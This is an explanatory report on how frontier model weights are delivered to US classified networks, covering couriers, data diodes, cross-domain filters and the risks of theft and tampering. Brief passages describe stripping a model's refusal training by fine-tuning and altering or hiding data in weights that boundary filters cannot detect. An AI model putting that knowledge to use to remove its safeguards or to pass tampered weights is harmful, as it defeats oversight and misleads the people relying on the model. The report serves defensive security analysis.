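# Controls on Moving Frontier Model Weights Into and Out of Classified Networks

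## What is a classified network, and why do frontier model weights end up on one?

A classified network is a government network that carries secret or more sensitive information and is kept separate from the internet. Since 2024 the United States has been putting commercial frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, on such networks. Analysts and officers want to use the models on classified documents but are not allowed to send those documents to a company's public service, so the models have to be installed on the networks that hold the documents.

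A frontier model comes as a set of files, and these files and every later version of them have to cross the boundary around the classified network. Governments built the controls at that boundary (filtering hardware, rules on discs and drives, a short list of people who may copy files) mostly to keep their own secrets in and malicious software out. These controls are a poor fit for a frontier model because its files are very large and the secret they contain belongs to a company and starts out on the less protected side.

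### Weights as files

A language model is a very long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and their final values are the model's weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, who single out weights for special protection because they combine the results of expensive computing, data collection and processing, and improvements to algorithms.

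Someone who copies the file gets the benefit of that work without repeating it. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in service, a competitor could reuse, retrain or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. Nevo and colleagues more cautiously expect that in some cases, though not all, a thief would get use of the full model for a tiny fraction of what training cost. Their caution seems right, since a thief still needs suitable computers and software that matches the model's design. But running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did.

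The size of the file is a simple product:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and the space it takes up depends on how precisely the developer stores it. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 2 terabytes at two bytes. One trillion is only an illustrative figure, since developers seldom publish the sizes of their frontier models. A 1-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. It would also just about fit in the memory of one standard server, which has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each.

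A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of them, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are in the weights or in layers closely tied to them. Whoever has the weights can therefore strip out these safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The usual method is fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that models whose weights are not public share this weakness. By 2024, researchers had shown that fine-tuning could undo the guardrails of both Meta's downloadable Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service.

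That is a fair objection to restricting open releases, but it does little to reduce the harm of a theft. OpenAI can monitor its fine-tuning service and close an account, but it can't monitor or cut off a copy on someone else's machine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the same losses for models that anyone may download, since the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor or moderate what people do. Safeguards that work outside the weights, such as filters that screen questions and answers, aren't copied with the file.

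### Secret and top secret networks

The US government classifies information at three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. Secret data travels on SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) and top secret data on JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System). The *DISN Connection Process Guide*, the Pentagon's manual for joining its networks, lists SIPRNet and a top secret service alongside NIPRNet, which carries sensitive but unclassified traffic. Special access programs further restrict particular secrets to people with specific approval. When data moves between two of these networks, engineers call the more classified one the high side and the less classified one the low side. The terms are relative, so SIPRNet is the high side to NIPRNet and the low side to JWICS.

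The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security rules for the Pentagon's cloud suppliers, sorts cloud services by a second set of labels called Impact Levels. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) covers Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 6 is for information up to Secret. The guide does not cover missions above Secret, which follow other policies.

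Officials nevertheless speak of a Level 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes it as the level for highly restricted data, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA's cloud guide once had a section on services above Secret, but the agency deleted it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, which lists changes to an early edition. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how the Pentagon wants a Level 6 cloud built, but much less about Level 7.

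### Air gaps and guarded links

People often describe classified networks as air-gapped. Strictly, an air gap means that a system has no ordinary network connection to less trusted networks, so data crosses only when a person moves it, but people now use the term in other ways too. In 2022, a group that writes security rules for issuers of website certificates debated its definition. Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, reproduces the candidates, one of which required that the two systems have no physical connection and that any transfer be manual. Its proposer wanted to add "or wirelessly". NIST's *logical perimeter*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, applies the term to the place where a responsible person reviews what leaves a system. TechTarget's *air gapping* describes a looser version, the logical air gap, in which two systems share a network and only measures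 such as encryption and access rules separate them.

Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which summarises the Pentagon's requirements, describes a Level 6 cloud as a closed enclave (a separately guarded group of computers) that connects only to SIPRNet. Because of that connection, the cloud is not air-gapped in the strict sense. The provider must dedicate the infrastructure to government work, house it in facilities approved for classified material and keep it physically separate from customers outside the federal government. Federal tenants need only be separated from each other by software. Microsoft runs its own Level 6 cloud from three regions (clusters of data centres) more than 500 miles apart.

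So a model in such a cloud can't be reached from the internet, but it is still on a large network. SIPRNet in turn can exchange data with other networks through cross-domain solutions, which are approved systems that filter what passes between levels of classification. The DoD guide cites a standing Pentagon instruction on them. Someone guarding weights behind a true air gap can concentrate on people and the objects they carry, but in a cloud region they also have to trust the systems that filter its network connections.

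### Deployments since 2024

The first well-documented case came from Microsoft. On 2 May 2024 it switched on a service based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, running in a cloud cut off from the internet. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet. He called the environment air-gapped, again in the loose sense, since about 10,000 people could in theory reach it over a special government network. The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service when Microsoft announced it.

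Microsoft also made the model static, so it could read the files that users gave it but did not learn from them. This was meant to prevent the model from learning secrets and revealing them in its answers to other people. It also means that the model improves only when someone brings in a new model file.

Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's own classified systems, according to Federal News Network, and its Claude models ran there inside Maven, a military data system from the software company Palantir. In 2025, OpenAI supplied weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached a wider agreement with the Pentagon for classified use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, sets out the terms. The models run only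 in the cloud, security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and OpenAI runs and updates a set of safeguards. A March revision excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement.

OpenAI presented the cloud-only term as a barrier to autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device itself. The term also has a security benefit that the company did not stress, because keeping weights in a few data centres leaves fewer places where somebody could copy them.

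The Pentagon went from a few suppliers to many on 1 May 2026, when the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that will deploy at both Level 6 and Level 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes. Some of the eight mainly supply the cloud, so there may be fewer than eight families of models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract and others were still settling details, and the department gave no date for the models' arrival.

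By September some of the newer models were in use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers after a dispute over terms of use, and that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, to JWICS and into special access programs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, a report on the Pentagon's unclassified AI service). In late 2026 frontier models are running on some classified systems, and the Pentagon has partly carried out its plan to spread them across the secret and top secret networks.

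The plan implies frequent transfers across the boundary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the lead in AI changes hands every month, "maybe every week", and gave this as the reason for having several suppliers. If the department wants to keep up, it must move each supplier's new models onto every level of network that will use them.

### Theft and tampering

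Moving weights across the boundary of a classified network creates two risks. Someone may steal the weights by copying them and taking them out, or tamper with them on the way in, so that the network's users run a model that its developer did not make.

Theft and tampering can both happen anywhere on the delivery path, which includes every step, machine and person between the developer's copy and the copy that runs on the classified network. An insider, someone who misuses authorised access, is best placed to do either. A classified network has an advantage over an ordinary company against theft because its guards already check what goes out, but deployment also creates new copies of the weights and gives new people access to them. Tampering uses the inbound route, which the network has to keep open for updates, and nobody can spot altered weights by reading through a trillion numbers.

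Federal security rules rate each national security system low, moderate or high, separately for confidentiality (keeping information from the wrong people), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability. According to Microsoft, Level 6 covers information rated up to moderate for confidentiality and integrity. Microsoft's own secret cloud is authorised at high for both. The ratings apply to whole systems and the government's information in them, so they do not show that anyone has specifically considered a supplier's weights.

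How the dangers of theft and tampering compare also depends on the model. Michael said in May that the suppliers included makers of open models, a new effort for the department. Reflection is one such company. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so stealing them from a classified network gains a thief nothing unless the government has trained the model further on its own data. Tampering with them is still just as serious.

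The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also warned that stolen weights would carry the risks of openly released ones without the precautions that can go with an open release. There still appears to be no such confirmed case in early December 2026, though one recent incident comes close. Hackers broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, twice in October 2026. They reached customer records, datasets and "other AI-related data", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Whether that data included any weights is not public.

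The absence of recorded thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and a company or intelligence agency that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Weights have also leaked in ways people don't usually call theft. In 2023 Meta was sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers when copies appeared on a public forum. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, acknowledged that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. A government that runs a company's model on its own network is also a customer, and its staff and contractors are in much the same position as that employee.

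## How are model weights physically delivered to an isolated network?

The best documented delivery of frontier weights took place at Los Alamos in May 2025. An OpenAI representative arrived with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's latest reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the two other main US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. Joshua Keating described the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published by Vox in April 2026 after he visited the laboratory.

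*OpenAI and The Future of Self-Hosted Software* (Miller, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers carried the weights into a building where phones and other electronics are banned, installed them directly on the laboratory's hardware and connected the model to its network. The account is second-hand, repeating what OpenAI had said a week earlier, and Miller has a commercial interest because Miller's company, Replicated, sells tools for installing software on customers' own machines. Vox mentions one OpenAI representative, while Miller mentions several engineers. The difference matters for security because a defender would want to know whether anyone was ever alone with the drives, which neither account establishes.

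### Did the weights or the computer cross the boundary?

Venado began work in 2024 on unclassified science, such as materials and disease treatment, and the laboratory always planned to move it to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August 2025. If that date is right, the weights in the briefcases went to a computer that was not yet on the classified network, and the laboratory later moved the computer onto that network with the weights already on it.

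The laboratory's own statements suggest an earlier move. On 1 May 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the machine as moving to a classified network, and Mark Chadwick, an associate laboratory director, was already using the past tense: "This move happened quickly". On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving "earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe a move made that month. Keating may have taken the August date from this announcement. Both dates could also be right. Moving a supercomputer means cutting its old connections, clearing out old users and getting security approval, and the laboratory may have dated the move from the start of that work and Vox from the end. The laboratory should know when its own machine moved, so the move was probably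 under way when the briefcases arrived, but its statements give no date for the final switch.

Which controls applied depends on whether the briefcases came before or after the network move. If the briefcases came first, nobody had to pass the weights through the classified network's checks on incoming files. Security staff would have approved a whole computer with the model already in its storage. The weights would also have spent up to three months on a less protected system. If the network move came first, the briefcases were incoming media and should have gone through the usual checks.

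A laboratory can bring in weights already loaded on a computer only once per machine. Moving a computer onto a more classified network is fairly simple because no secrets leave, but moving it back out after it has held nuclear weapons data would mean wiping or destroying its storage. Any successor to o3 on Venado therefore has to cross the boundary as files. The laboratories are using AI models on Venado more, according to a 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory notice marking one year of the partnership. Los Alamos also planned two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one of them for weapons research. Each new classified machine that runs a commercial model needs its own copy of the weights, although three laboratories have so far needed only one copy because they share Venado.

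### The steps of a delivery

The published accounts of the Los Alamos delivery describe the journey and the installation, but neither Vox nor Miller mentions encryption, hashes, custody records or scanning. Most of the sequence below is therefore inferred from how organisations ordinarily bring software onto classified systems, and OpenAI and the laboratory may have done parts of it differently.

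1. Export. The developer's staff pick an exact version of the model and copy it from the company's protected storage to a separate computer. This storage is usually on a working network. According to a published summary of Edher (2026), in *So you think you can airgap?*, a conference talk by an Anthropic security engineer, a true air gap is impractical when researchers work remotely. The weights can't run by themselves, so the export also includes a description of the model's design, the table that converts text into numbers, and usually the software that runs the model.

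2. Encryption. The staff encrypt the files, write them to new drives and send the key by a different route. Someone who steals the drives then has a terabyte of data that they can't read.

3. Hash and signature. The staff compute a hash of each file, a short value that changes if the file changes, and sign the list of hashes so that the receiver can tell who approved it. They can hash both the encrypted files and the originals, which lets the receiver check once before decryption and again after it. A drive that reads 500 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes to get through a terabyte, so these checks are cheap.

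4. Custody record. Someone writes down the serial number of each drive and the number of each seal, and everyone who takes charge of the drives signs for them. A commercial model is normally unclassified when it leaves the developer, so the government's rules for carrying classified material don't automatically cover it. At this stage its protection depends mainly on the company's own procedures and its contract with the customer.

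5. Transport. At Los Alamos this was the armed escort and the locked briefcases.

6. Scanning. Staff at the receiving site connect the drives to an import station, a computer that they keep off the classified network and use to inspect incoming media for malicious software.

7. Copying inward. A data transfer officer, a person authorised to copy files to a classified system, moves the files across the boundary. A drive that has touched the classified side ordinarily stays there.

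8. Checking. Staff on the classified side compute the hashes again and compare them with the signed list.

9. Installation. Engineers copy the files to the computer that will run the model, load the weights into the memory of its chips and connect it to the users' network. They can then put test questions to the model and compare its answers with those from the developer's own copy. At Los Alamos, scientists now use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT.

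Steps 2 and 6 conflict. A scanner can't inspect the contents of an encrypted file, so somebody has to decrypt the weights first. If that happens at the import station, people who don't work for the developer have a complete, usable copy of the model on a computer outside the classified network. If the site waits until the files are inside the network, it has admitted a terabyte of data that nobody has inspected.

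Most security officers would probably decrypt and scan ordinary files before bringing them inside. The case for doing this with weights is weaker, because malware scanners mostly look for known malicious programs and would find little in an enormous table of numbers. Scanning therefore adds less protection than the signature does. A site could reasonably keep the weights encrypted until they are inside and scan only the accompanying software, which is far smaller and closer to what scanners are designed to check. The developer could also send its own cleared staff to watch the decryption. OpenAI has such staff, and in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* it promised the laboratories safety consultations with researchers who hold security clearances.

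In the Los Alamos delivery, the escort and briefcases protected the weights only during transport. Theft would also be easiest to notice then, because a missing briefcase is more obvious than a file copied at the export computer or import station.

### Drives, one-way links and cloud transfer services

A site can use a courier or send the files through a data diode, hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Staff place the files on a server on the less classified (low) side, and a server on the classified (high) side collects them. With a diode, nobody carries an object that contains the whole model, and every transfer goes through the same equipment, which can log it. A thief on the high side also can't send the weights back out through an inbound diode. However, the receiver can't request missing data, so the sender has to add redundant data or send the files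 more than once.

In the third route, the developer gives the weights to a cloud company, which moves them from its ordinary cloud into a region it runs for classified work. Most frontier weights probably now arrive this way, though this is inferred from where the models run. Microsoft's GPT-4 service for the intelligence agencies and OpenAI's models for the Pentagon are both in the cloud.

A transfer service still uses either a link or drives, but a cloud company operates it. The company already has a practised route and cleared staff because it must keep bringing its own software updates into the classified region. The government customer may never handle the files, but it also sees less of the transfer, and the developer has to trust a second company with the weights, its most valuable asset. The added exposure is smaller where the cloud company already has a copy because it hosts the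 same model for ordinary customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's.

Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported in July that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. The operators of a new site could load the first models before connecting it to a classified network, as happened with Venado if Vox's dates are right. They would need one of the other routes for models added after that.

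For a single isolated computer that gets a new model once or twice a year, a courier makes sense. An approved link would take money and time to set up, sit idle between deliveries, and leave a permanent path into the network that somebody has to guard. A courier makes less sense when deliveries are frequent, because every trip creates another portable copy of the model and another set of handovers, and people get careless with routines. The Pentagon wants to keep up with several suppliers, which already suggests frequent deliveries. Vincent reported that the military is also starting to use frontier models tuned for its own work. A tuned model has different weights from the commercial version, so a supplier has to deliver it separately, although the supplier can sometimes send only the changes.

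### How long a terabyte takes

The time that a link needs depends on the size of the file and the speed of the link:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits, since file sizes are given in bytes and link speeds in bits per second. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for an older office network, transferring it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

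One terabyte may be low for a current frontier model. The summary of Edher's talk describes the weights of Anthropic's Claude models as "multi-terabyte", so the table also gives figures for an illustrative 5-terabyte model.

| Route or medium | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Link at 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| Link at 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| Link at 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
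| CDs (700 megabytes each) | about 1,430 | about 7,140 |
| Single-layer DVDs (4.7 gigabytes each) | 213 | 1,064 |
| Portable drives (8 terabytes each) | 1 | 1 |

The link times assume that the link runs at full speed. At 80 per cent of that speed, a 22-hour transfer takes about 28 hours, and sending everything twice to cover for lost pieces doubles the time. A filter that inspects the files may also be slower than the link, in which case the formula should use the filter's speed.

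The disc counts matter because some sites prefer write-once discs, which nobody can reuse to carry data back out. That preference was reasonable for documents and small programs, but a frontier model would fill 213 DVDs, each with its own label and log entry. At about five minutes a disc, one burner would need nearly 18 hours to write them, and someone would then have to read them all in at the other end. The largest common Blu-ray discs hold 100 gigabytes, so ten would be enough, which makes write-once media practical, though still slow. Tape is another option, since a single cartridge of LTO-9, a standard type of tape, holds 18 terabytes. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data in a robotic tape library, according to Vox.

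A courier can also be faster than a network link. If a delivery takes 12 hours, from the first copy at the developer to the last copy at the site, a 1-terabyte model moves at an effective speed of about 185 megabits a second, which is faster than a 100-megabit link but slower than a 1-gigabit one. A 5-terabyte model can be delivered in the same time if staff copy several drives at once, which raises the effective speed to about 926 megabits a second, slightly slower than the 1-gigabit link. A site with a 10-gigabit link would not save time by using a courier.

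These transfer times are all short compared with the preparation. Even sending 5 terabytes over the slowest link in the table would have taken less than one per cent of the 18 months that Microsoft spent on its isolated GPT-4 service.

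## What does a cross-domain solution do?

Weights that arrive over a network link, rather than on physical media, pass through a cross-domain solution, the approved filter between networks of different classification. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a set of Pentagon slides (Adam, 2024), explains that a firewall blocks some traffic on a connection that is normally open, while a cross-domain solution allows some transfers across one that is normally closed. Most firewalls can also forward the original network traffic once they have approved it, which a cross-domain solution does not do. A cross-domain solution examines a file's contents as well as its destination.

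### Access, transfer and multilevel systems

An access solution lets a person at one desk use networks of different classification without moving files between them. Keyboard and mouse signals travel down to the less classified network, and a picture of its screen travels back up. Adam's slides describe this as the most widely deployed kind of cross-domain solution. Its main benefit is that staff need fewer computers on their desks.

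A cross-domain solution could let analysts at classified desks use a model on an unclassified network, so the weights would not have to move. But the analysts want to ask about classified documents, which would mean typing secrets into the unclassified network. Putting the model on the classified network and letting people use it from a less classified one would be worse. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises against ever using an untrusted device on the less classified network this way, because someone who controls the device could read the screen and send commands to the classified system.

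A transfer solution is the kind of cross-domain solution that can deliver model weights. It moves files and messages between networks, in one direction or both.

A multilevel solution keeps data at several classification levels in one system, labels every item and shows each user only what that user may see. One multilevel system could in principle hold a single copy of a model for both secret and top secret users, leaving fewer copies to guard. But the Australian Signals Directorate considers such systems very difficult to prove secure, and Australia had no authorised ones when the agency last updated its guide in 2021. The Pentagon uses them mainly for databases and file storage.

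### How a file gets through a transfer system

Suppose an analyst needs to move a PDF report from an unclassified network up to a secret one. The analyst places the file on a low-side server, which checks who sent it and whether that person may send files by this route. The system then ends the network connection, keeps the file, discards the network messages that carried it and opens a new connection to send the content onwards. Engineers call this a protocol break. It is useful because attackers can hide malicious data in the messages' headers, which contain addresses and other handling information, as Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* notes.

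Next, software takes the PDF apart. A PDF can contain text, pictures, fonts, attachments and small programs. The software opens each attachment and treats it as a new file. It scans for known malware, checks every part against rules about what a PDF may contain, and removes whatever breaks those rules.

A more thorough method, content disarm and reconstruction, replaces the original file instead of trying to clean it. The software writes a description of the report, discards the PDF and builds a new one from the description. Everfox, which sells such systems, claims that this removes even attacks that nobody has seen before. That is plausible for malicious code hidden in a PDF's structure, but the software that first opens the original may have flaws. A cautious designer therefore rebuilds the file on the far side of a data diode, so that the original never crosses it.

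The description crosses the diode. Software on the high side checks it again, builds the new PDF and releases it to a server for the analyst to collect. The new report reads like the old one but is made of different bytes. If the system finds anything suspicious or unfamiliar at any stage, it should stop the transfer, according to AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud company. The system also logs each decision.

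Agencies accept this complexity because the alternative is often a backlog of blocked files. In Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*, John Meyer of the contractor Arcfield says that cleaning an infected document lets it reach its reader instead of sitting in quarantine.

### Why a diode stops leaks but not bad files

A common kind of data diode is a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Nothing on the receiving side can send light back down the fibre, so a software fault or a wrong setting can't reverse the flow. A firewall gives a weaker guarantee because it depends on its software working correctly.

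The diode, though, carries whatever the transmitter sends, including a virus or a model that someone has altered. Only the filters on either side inspect the content.

A diode also guarantees one-way flow only on its own fibre. Many classified networks need to send data down as well as up, and a system that does both should have two separate paths with a one-way device in each. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), which contains Australia's current rules, requires the two paths to be isolated and independently filtered. Malware that arrives by the upward path can still try to send secrets out by the downward one, and the agency's older guide lists this among the main threats. An inbound diode therefore can't stop a thief from taking weights out by another route.

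### Why the downward path needs stricter review

A malicious file that enters the network can do serious damage, but defenders may be able to isolate and repair the machines it reaches, whereas they can't recall a secret that has left. Secrets are also harder to recognise than malware. Scanners can check files against lists of known malicious programs, but there is no such list of sentences that would reveal a secret. Logiq, a British consultancy, points out that a technically clean file can still be unacceptable to release, for instance because the sender forgot to remove a comment or tracked change.

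Governments therefore add human approval. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires a designated trusted person to approve everything that moves from a classified system to a less classified one. Software helps by checking for classification markings and forbidden words. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that word filters alone won't stop a deliberate thief, because the ways to hide data inside a valid file are "effectively unlimited". It says a system that handles complex files can reduce how much hidden data gets out but probably can't stop it entirely.

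All of this review is designed to protect the government's secrets. A commercial model's weights are normally unclassified and carry no markings, so a filter that checks for markings would probably let them through. Two simpler rules would be more useful: allowing only a short list of file types that excludes weights on the downward path, and limiting volume. The Australian guide calls for alerts or blocks when traffic passes a set size, and GCSB's *Diodes* advises agencies to watch for sudden changes in the volume crossing a diode.

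The size of a frontier model makes a volume limit powerful:

days needed = file size ÷ daily limit

With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day on downward traffic, a 1-terabyte model would take 1,000 days to transfer out. Such a limit would probably be workable for a network whose downward traffic is mostly messages and short documents. It would have to apply to all users' combined transfers, since a thief could otherwise split the file across several accounts. No public American rule seems to require a limit designed to protect model weights.

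### Who sets the American requirements

The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), sets the security requirements for the US government's cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. It began work in 2017 and became a formal office in February 2019. A January 2022 White House memorandum clarified its powers and required defence and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain systems.

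The office's main programme, Raise the Bar, covers how companies design, build and test cross-domain solutions and how agencies use them. It applies to every system that protects US classified information or that American companies sell for export. The requirements are not public. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* directs readers to Intelink, a set of government networks, for the standards. Outsiders have to piece them together from officials' slides and companies that sell compliant products.

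The newest public version is 4.1, dated July 2022. Adam still cited it in a later edition of the slides, from October 2024, which also says that the office updates the requirements every year. If so, there are probably newer versions that aren't public.

Under the best-known requirement, as Owl Cyber Defense describes it, traffic to or from a high-threat network must pass through hardware that enforces one-way transfer, such as a data diode. The company defines a high-threat network as one, such as the internet, where an attacker is or could be operating, or whose security is poor or unknown. Owl sells diodes, so it has a reason to read the requirement broadly. Still, an AI developer's ordinary network is connected to the internet and would fit almost any version of this definition. A direct link for moving weights from that network to a classified one would therefore need a diode or something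 equivalent.

The US Department of Defense has its own policy on top of the NSA's requirements. *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) tells the department's agencies to use an existing shared service if one meets their needs, and otherwise to look first at products on an approved list, which officials call the baseline. The policy's last change, in 2017, was only administrative, so it still names the predecessor of the NSA's office. DISA still lists the policy among those behind its guide to connecting networks, which suggests it remains in force.

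### How a system gets approved

An agency that wants a new connection must first confirm that it needs one and decide whether to buy a product, modify one or build its own. According to Adam's slides, building a new system takes two to five years or more and costs millions of dollars.

A new or modified product then goes to a certified laboratory. In a full assessment, the testers examine every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. After a later change, they can test just the parts that changed. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* describes a months-long assessment that included penetration testing, in which experts attack the system to find weaknesses. More testing follows at the site because a well-designed product can still be badly installed.

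An official must then authorise the system itself, and a Pentagon risk committee, or a working group acting for it, must decide whether connecting the two networks is an acceptable risk to the department as a whole. Afterwards, the agency must keep installing security fixes and have the system reaccredited every year. The whole process can take months or years, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*. Connections to top secret networks and special access programs may follow a different process, about which less is public.

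Australia publishes more detail on routine checks. Its rules require tests of every gateway at least every six months and after each configuration change. Staff must also compare a sample of logged transfer events with the security policy at least every three months. Without these checks, a failure that lets forbidden files through might go unnoticed, because users rarely complain about a filter unless it blocks too much.

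Moving weights between networks does not require a new system. In June 2025, DISA received approval to use Amazon's cross-domain solution between the unclassified and secret parts of Citadel, its software development platform. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) contrasts the solution with older methods such as burning CDs by hand. AWS Diode, Amazon's own transfer service for classified cloud regions, has an option for compiled code, which is software translated into machine instructions that are very hard for a person to read. The government has therefore already accepted electronic transfer of files that a reviewer can't easily read. No public source shows whether any developer has sent weights this way.

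### Britain's pattern for importing data

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been more open about how to design these systems. It published 13 principles, each tied to a type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. The NCSC also published a separate pattern for importing data safely, which the vendor Glasswall sums up as "transform and verify" in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*. Software converts a complicated file to a simple format, and a chip with circuits configured for that one job checks the result.

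Splitting the work between software and a chip makes sense because software that can take a PDF apart is complicated, probably has flaws and has to handle the attacker's file directly. The chip only has to check a simple format, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly, and an attacker who takes over the software still has to get past the chip. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) adds that imports and exports should flow separately, as Australia's rules also require.

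In May 2026 the NCSC published six principles to replace the earlier 13 in new designs, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary. The agency is also retiring the import pattern and has promised new patterns. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) objects to treating the problem as "a single appliance which sits between two networks". The new guidance instead describes a pipeline of steps that each add confidence in the data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

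The new approach suits weights better than the old one because inspecting files at the boundary reveals only a little about a model. The developer who signs the files and the engineers who test the installed model can learn much more.

### What a filter can check in a file of weights

A file of weights in a modern format is much simpler than a PDF. It begins with a header that lists the model's arrays, which are tables of numbers, and gives each array's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file. The numbers follow, one after another.

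A filter can check that the file is within the permitted size, that the header follows the format, and that the names and shapes match a list from the developer. It can also check the arithmetic:

bytes in an array = product of its dimensions × bytes per number

An array of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers at two bytes each takes up exactly 536,870,912 bytes. If the header sets aside more than that, or the file contains bytes that belong to no array, the filter should reject the file. It can also reject files that contain impossible values, such as infinity, and files in older formats that can run code when opened.

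These checks are worthwhile because they protect the software that will load the model. They are also simple enough for a British-style hardware checker, since weights are already in about the simplest form a file can take.

Each new model may have arrays with different names and shapes, and AWS warns that changing a cross-domain system's rules can be cumbersome once officials have approved the system. It would therefore be better to approve one general rule, that every delivery must match a list the developer has signed, than to write each model's arrays into the rules.

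None of these checks shows what the model will do. A person can notice false orders by reading a PDF, but nobody can find bad advice by reading weights, because each answer depends on a huge number of them acting together. An insider could alter the model to give bad advice on one subject without changing the file's size, names or shapes, or pushing any number out of its normal range, and the filter would pass the altered file.

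It also can't tell whether the numbers contain other data. If one bit of each number held something unrelated to the model, a model with one trillion parameters would carry 125 gigabytes of hidden data. The model might still work almost as well, since developers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory. Hidden data would be far more serious on the way out of a classified network than on the way in, where the danger is limited because the data does nothing unless a program on the classified side extracts it.

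### Cleaning and encryption work badly for weights

The best defense against hidden content in a document is to rebuild the file. The equivalent for weights would be to round every number slightly, which would destroy data hidden in the least significant digits. But rounding would also change the model, and the file would no longer match the developer's hash or signature. The site would lose its best evidence that the weights are genuine in order to protect against a lesser danger.

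That is a poor tradeoff for incoming weights. A site could instead rebuild only the header and copy the numbers unchanged, if the developer had signed a separate hash for each array. Rebuilding is also not a universal rule. GCSB (2025) tells New Zealand agencies that some file types, such as XML (a text format for structured data), do not benefit from conversion.

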